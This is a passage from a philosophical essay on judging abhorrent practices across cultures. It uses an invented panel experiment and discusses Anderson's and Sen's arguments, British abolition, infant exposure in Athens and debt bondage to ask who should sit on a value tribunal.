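An experimenter could make this comparison without a list of correct verdicts by asking panels to judge the same practice under different labels. Suppose a boarding school takes children at seven, lets them go home twice a year and punishes them for talking to outsiders. Half the panels read that it is a traditional English school, and the other half read an otherwise identical description saying that a small religious sect runs it. The experimenter then compares panels from one culture with panels from several.

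| Panels | Condemn the sect's school | Condemn the English school |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From one culture | 70% | 40% |
| From several cultures | 55% | 55% |

The mixed panels are more even-handed in these invented results. If the label is irrelevant, it must have led some of the uniform panels to judge wrongly, whether the school is abhorrent or tolerable.

But the mixed panels are no more accurate. If the school is abhorrent, both kinds of panel are right 55% of the time on average. If it is tolerable, both are right 45% of the time. The mixed panels spread their errors more fairly without making fewer of them, as the mixed jury pools in Florida may have done. This fairness is valuable to the sect, but it doesn't show that the panels are better at recognising abhorrent values.

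The test also works only if the cases are alike in every way that matters. This is fairly easy to arrange when only the defendant's race changes. It is harder with customs, because the same act can have different effects in different cultures. Cutting a boy's hair against his will is usually a minor matter, but it may be a serious violation for a Sikh boy whose religion forbids it. A tribunal that treated the two cases alike would ignore an important difference.

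Someone has to decide which differences between cases are relevant, and that decision can itself be a moral judgement. A slaveholding court might have punished thieves equally whatever their religion or wealth, and so passed many tests of even-handedness. If a critic had complained that it treated slaves and free people differently, its judges would have replied that the cases were not alike.

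## Hearing those affected and learning from distant observers

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen each propose a way to correct judges who can't see their own prejudice, like those of a slaveholding court. Anderson wants people harmed by a practice to challenge those who benefit from it. Sen wants judges to consider how the practice looks to distant people who don't share local habits. Neither argument uses the Hong–Page theorem, and because both are about removing bias, they apply to a choice between two verdicts as well as to a search among many.

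### Power and moral blindness

Anderson opens one lecture on abolition with the slave trader John Newton. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade. He looked back on it in horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. He had worked on slave ships, so he must have known what happened on them.

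Anderson's explanation is that power biases moral judgement. People easily confuse what they want with what is right. Other people usually correct them by complaining or refusing to cooperate. But someone with unaccountable power can ignore complaints and force others to cooperate, and may sincerely come to believe that the resulting rules are fair. The philosopher Agnes Tam explains in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that Anderson takes this psychology from the American philosopher John Dewey and applies it to groups as well as individuals.

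Even opponents of slavery could have this bias. Nicolas de Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, accepted that slavery violated human rights but wanted to phase it out over decades. He imagined that slaves freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly. Anderson points out in the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) that Condorcet demanded equal rights for women immediately. That comparison doesn't prove bias, since he feared violence from freeing slaves at once but not from giving women equal rights. His trust in the masters is better evidence, because their record of rape and murder gave him little reason to trust them.

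Anderson describes how Black people corrected mistakes like these. White abolitionists tended to object to slavery's cruelty and to offer slaves pity and protection. Black abolitionists replied that Black people were owed freedom, dignity and full legal rights. Slaves who freed themselves or served in wars gave white people evidence against the belief that slaves were unfit for freedom. In the French Caribbean and the American South, slaves also broke tools, ran away and defended themselves against violent masters. According to Tam's account of Anderson, the authorities responded to the unrest by granting slaves some rights, such as Saturday afternoons off.

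Slaveholders often claimed that their slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson answers that slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved.

The correction continued after emancipation. Freed people were growing food for themselves instead of sugar, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. Many white people took the lower production and shorter working hours as signs of laziness. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, and concludes that in each case freed people won more freedom by taking part in disputes over working conditions than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them. Nobody can observe what would have happened without their participation, but the conclusion is plausible, given how long a delay Condorcet was willing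 to accept.

### Judging a change by its process

Almost everyone now agrees that abolition was progress, but people tend to approve of the changes that produced their own views. In *Interview by Simon Cushing*, Anderson (2014) asks whether anything in the process of change could indicate progress "without just begging the question". In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) answers that we have reason to believe a change is progress if people reached it by learning. People can learn by reducing bias and by carrying out "experiments in living", in which they live under a new rule and find out whether they can accept the results.

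Anderson compares the first method to a double-blind drug trial, in which neither the patients nor the researchers treating them know who is getting the real drug. Blinding makes the result more reliable by removing a known source of wishful thinking, though it doesn't guarantee a correct result. In the same way, we can distrust a planter's opinion of slavery because he profits from it, without first assuming that slavery is wrong.

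Anderson's method still relies on the moral assumption that slaves' acceptance matters. As a contractualist, Anderson holds that moral principles are those that everyone, including slaves, could accept together. A slaveholder who thought that slaves' acceptance didn't matter would learn nothing from their refusal. The escapes do refute slaveholders who claimed that their slaves were content, because that defense depended on what slaves wanted. So the method can correct the false beliefs that people use to defend a practice, but it can't persuade someone who openly denies that the victims count. A value tribunal may hear from both kinds of defender.

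Anderson also accepts that social movements aren't inherently progressive. The interviewer mentions the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against gun control using many techniques that British abolitionists invented. Anderson suggests asking whether a movement speaks "truth to power". But opponents often disagree about who holds power. Gun owners may see themselves as resisting the state, while their critics see a rich lobby that intimidates politicians.

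### How much slaves took part in British abolition

Anderson uses British abolition as a leading example. The movement began in 1787 and spread quickly. Anti-Slavery International's *Anti-Slavery Movement* counts more than 300 petitions to parliament from England and 187 from Scotland. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes a boycott of slave-grown sugar that united people across social and religious divides. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution then halted the campaign for a time. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

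Tam objects that slaves in the colonies had no equal or direct part in this movement. Its founders, and most of the people who signed petitions and gave up sugar, were white Britons who spoke on the slaves' behalf. A few former slaves were prominent authors in the movement, but that didn't amount to equal participation. Ottobah Cugoano published an attack on the trade in 1787, and Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, was well known among abolitionists. An article from The Open University therefore goes too far when it describes British abolition as a movement "from above" that had no connection with the voices of former slaves.

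Animal Charity Evaluators reports a consensus among historians that the threat of revolt played no major role in Britain's 1807 decision to abolish the slave trade, and that opponents of abolition invoked the threat far more than supporters did. But slaves in Haiti won their freedom by force, and a later revolt in Demerara, in what is now Guyana, eventually made British opinion more favourable to emancipation. Historians also think the Jamaican revolt of 1831–32 helped bring about the 1833 act abolishing slavery. Anderson's account therefore fits the end of British slavery better than the end of the British slave trade.

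Tam's deeper objection is that many Britons arguably knew slavery was wrong long before 1787. They went along with it because it was normal in their society, and changed when campaigners persuaded them that the trade dishonoured the nation. If so, the movement changed what people were willing to do about slavery without correcting their judgement of it, so it offers little evidence about how a tribunal could judge better. Anderson could reply that much of the public called the trade a necessary evil. People who profit from an evil have a motive to believe it is necessary, so this may have been the sort of biased judgement Anderson describes.

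### When victims are absent, divided or mistaken

Some of those affected can't challenge anyone. A pig that struggles to get out of a crate gives some evidence about the crate, as fleeing slaves did about slavery, but it can't organise a boycott or answer a farmer's arguments. Future generations can't even struggle. Advocates have to speak for animals and future generations, and may misunderstand them or have interests of their own. Laws against animal cruelty show that advocates can succeed, but Anderson's reason for trusting the process is weaker when the victims can't correct their advocates.

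Those affected may also disagree with one another. In 1908, British women founded a national league to oppose votes for women. Anderson could argue that people sometimes learn to accept a rule because they see no prospect of changing it. This is often true, but a tribunal that discounted every contented witness for this reason would be assuming that the practice was bad. It would do better to check whether people stay when leaving is safe and affordable. This test works for adults in a closed community, but less well for their children, who have known no other life.

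People who are right about a harm can also choose the wrong remedy. In the late nineteenth century, many American women knew from experience how much damage a drunken husband could do, and their organisations campaigned to ban alcohol. The United States did so in 1920 but repealed the ban in 1933, after it had enriched smugglers and gangsters. A tribunal should therefore give great weight to victims' testimony about what a practice is like, but less to their testimony about what would happen if the tribunal excluded it.

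None of these problems justifies leaving victims out, because the people who benefit from a practice can also be divided or mistaken, and they have a motive to defend it.

### Choosing a case by its ending

Even a perfect account of abolition would be weak evidence that moral judgement generally improves when those affected challenge it. Philosophers study abolition because they already know it ended well. If they studied Prohibition instead, the same kind of campaign would seem much less reliable.

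Suppose a historian studies ten abhorrent practices that societies abolished, and finds that victims had resisted nine of them. If victims had also resisted 90 of 100 abhorrent practices that survived, then resistance would not predict which practices ended. The historian would have to choose cases without regard to how they turned out. They would also have to include campaigns against tolerable practices, to find out how often challenges lead people to condemn something they should have left alone.

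Resistance to slavery often failed. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the historian Christopher Brown's views, slaves periodically attacked slavery in many civilisations, but lasting and successful moral advocacy against it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. After Spartacus's revolt, for example, the Romans crucified about 6,000 survivors, and slavery continued. Since slaves had resisted elsewhere too, something else must have been different in Britain. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, emphasises the circumstances that the American Revolution and its aftermath created.

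Anderson could answer that a crushed revolt doesn't count as a test, because the method requires a challenge that powerful people can't ignore. But we may know a challenge was impossible to ignore only because it succeeded. To avoid this circularity, a researcher would have to decide in advance what counts as a serious challenge, for instance by how many people took part and whether they could publish their complaints.

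Philosophers who credit reasoning with moral progress have a similar problem. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, argue that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. Some of the arguments they examine rely, like Anderson's, on particular historical examples. The psychology of power gives Anderson's argument some support that doesn't depend on abolition, since we can know that people shouldn't be judges in their own cause without studying the history of slavery.

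### Open and closed impartiality

Newborns are among the victims who can't speak for themselves. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), the Scottish philosopher and economist Adam Smith discussed the ancient Greek practice of abandoning unwanted infants to die. Almost every Greek state allowed it, including Athens, and Smith noted that Plato and Aristotle approved of it. He thought long custom had made the practice seem acceptable, so philosophers who should have condemned it instead defended it with far-fetched arguments about the public good.

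The Athenians had intelligence and debate, but in Sen's view they also needed to consider how the custom looked from somewhere else. Smith had proposed that we judge our conduct by imagining how an "impartial spectator", someone fair with no stake in the matter, would see it. Bréban and Gilardone (2020) note that Sen has claimed since 2002 to derive his theory of justice from this idea.

Sen (2009), in *Closed and Open Impartiality*, a chapter of *The Idea of Justice*, distinguishes two ways of being impartial:

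- **Closed impartiality** considers only the judgements of people within a given group, such as the citizens of one country.
- **Open impartiality** also considers judgements from outside the group, to avoid local prejudice.

Sen's main example of closed impartiality is the "original position" of the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls imagines the members of a society choosing its basic rules without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, talented or not, so that they can't favour themselves. But if every member believes that newborns have no claim to life, concealing who is rich won't make anyone question that belief. Sen calls this fault "procedural parochialism".

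Outsiders can help because they may not have learned to regard the practice as normal, and they usually gain nothing from it. Sen doesn't think their opinions must prevail. He distinguishes people who are entitled to a say because they belong to the group from people whose views are worth hearing because they may reveal something. A foreigner might have no right to vote on Athenian law and still ask a question that no Athenian had thought of.

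This makes Sen's argument more modest than the claim that a diverse tribunal judges better. Smith's spectator is imaginary, so in principle one thoughtful Athenian could have consulted it with no foreigner present. In practice, people probably can't imagine an outsider's view very well if they have never heard one. Fraser (2012), in *Distant voices*, questions whether people can meet the impartial spectator's demands at all. If a real outsider is present, insiders at least don't have to imagine that person's view.

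### Prejudice from a distance

Distant observers are also influenced by habit. Smith condemned infanticide as a member of a Christian society that had taught him to abhor it, and an Athenian could have said that he was only comparing one custom with another. Smith was right because infanticide harms infants, not because he was distant from Athens. An outsider's disagreement is therefore a reason to re-examine a practice, but it doesn't settle whether the practice is abhorrent.

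It also matters which outsiders a tribunal consults. Most of the Athenians' Greek neighbours abandoned infants too, so they would have seen nothing wrong with the practice. The Egyptians raised all their children, according to ancient writers. But an observer may learn nothing even from a contrast like this. The Roman historian Tacitus reported that Jews thought it wrong to kill unwanted children, but his description of their customs was hostile and he drew no lesson for Rome. Slavery is a harder case, because societies with no contact accepted it independently.

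The seven-society study of moral parochialism found that people condemn a wrong less severely if it happened far away, so distant judges may be too lenient. They can also be too harsh. From 1885 to 1951, Canada banned the potlatch, a ceremony at which Indigenous hosts on the Pacific coast gave away property. Officials and missionaries thought it wasteful and uncivilised. These outsiders also had power over the people who practised it, so they had the bias that Anderson describes as well as their own culture's prejudices.

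Sen can reply that open impartiality requires people to examine outsiders' reasons, not to obey them. Canadian officials would have had to listen to the potlatch hosts and explain why giving away one's own property was so objectionable. This is a good reply to the charge that Sen would let foreigners impose their prejudices, but it doesn't settle what to do when both sides have listened and still disagree. Fraser concludes that Sen's openness gives people too little basis for challenging entrenched beliefs, which may simply persist side by side. Rasmussen and Den Uyl (2016) instead object, in *Why Justice?*, that Sen's account leaves out some perspectives on the nature of justice.

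Sen answers the problem of disagreement with the partial agreement that Stich allowed for, in which people with different ideas of justice still agree that some injustices are worse than the alternatives. For Priya and Jonas, that agreement would exclude the sadists but leave open the question of the closed communities.

British abolition could also support Sen's idea that distant observers can see a wrong that local people have learned to accept. Tam's evidence that most campaigners were white Britons who lived far from the plantations counts against Anderson's reading but fits Sen's idea, though imperfectly, because Britons profited from the trade and bought the sugar. Since the same case can support either argument, it doesn't show which kind of member a tribunal should prefer.

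### Perspectives and seats

Anderson's argument favours members with a great deal at stake and Sen's favours members with nothing at stake, but a tribunal could include both. The philosopher James Bohman (2006) offers a way to decide what such members should add. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Epistemic Benefits of Diversity*, he argues that inclusion should aim to make more perspectives available, not simply more opinions or interests. He uses "perspective" to mean what people are in a position to notice because of their experience and place in society, whereas Gaus uses the word more broadly, to include people's standards for evaluating a society.

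Suppose a tribunal has to rule on debt bondage, in which people work for a lender until they have paid off a loan. Two former bonded labourers may know equally well how lenders inflate the debt, yet one wants a ban and the other a limit on the length of service. They have similar perspectives but different opinions. A lender has an interest in keeping the system. If the tribunal reserved seats for opinions or interests, it would have to include someone who defended bondage. To represent perspectives, it would look for people who knew how bondage worked from different positions, such as a labourer, a labourer's child and a village shopkeeper.

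For Bohman, a conclusion is better supported if it holds up when people examine it from many perspectives. If the labourers, their children and the shopkeeper all report that lenders falsify the accounts, the tribunal can be more confident that they do. But as with judges from different slaveholding societies, agreement is weak evidence if people miss the same mistake from every perspective.

Perspectives and interests are also hard to separate in practice. The lender knows things about the system that nobody else does, and the labourers may want compensation. A tribunal could hear the lender as a witness without a vote. Anderson's argument suggests that testimony alone may not be enough for the labourers, since powerful people are good at ignoring it. The labourers might need a seat, or at least the right to demand a written answer and appeal against the ruling.

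These arguments sometimes favour demographic diversity. A tribunal ruling on foot-binding should hear from people whose feet were bound, all of whom were women. But a woman from a family that never practised it would serve as one of Sen's outsiders. Anderson complains that philosophers are demographically unrepresentative and so poorly placed to know what other people can accept. An organiser can address this by finding the people who bear a practice's burdens, without matching the demographics of the whole population.

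Proportional representation could even exclude the people these arguments give reason to include. Bonded labourers may be rare enough that a small tribunal chosen by lot would probably include none. Foreign observers aren't part of the population, so they would have no seats on a proportional tribunal.
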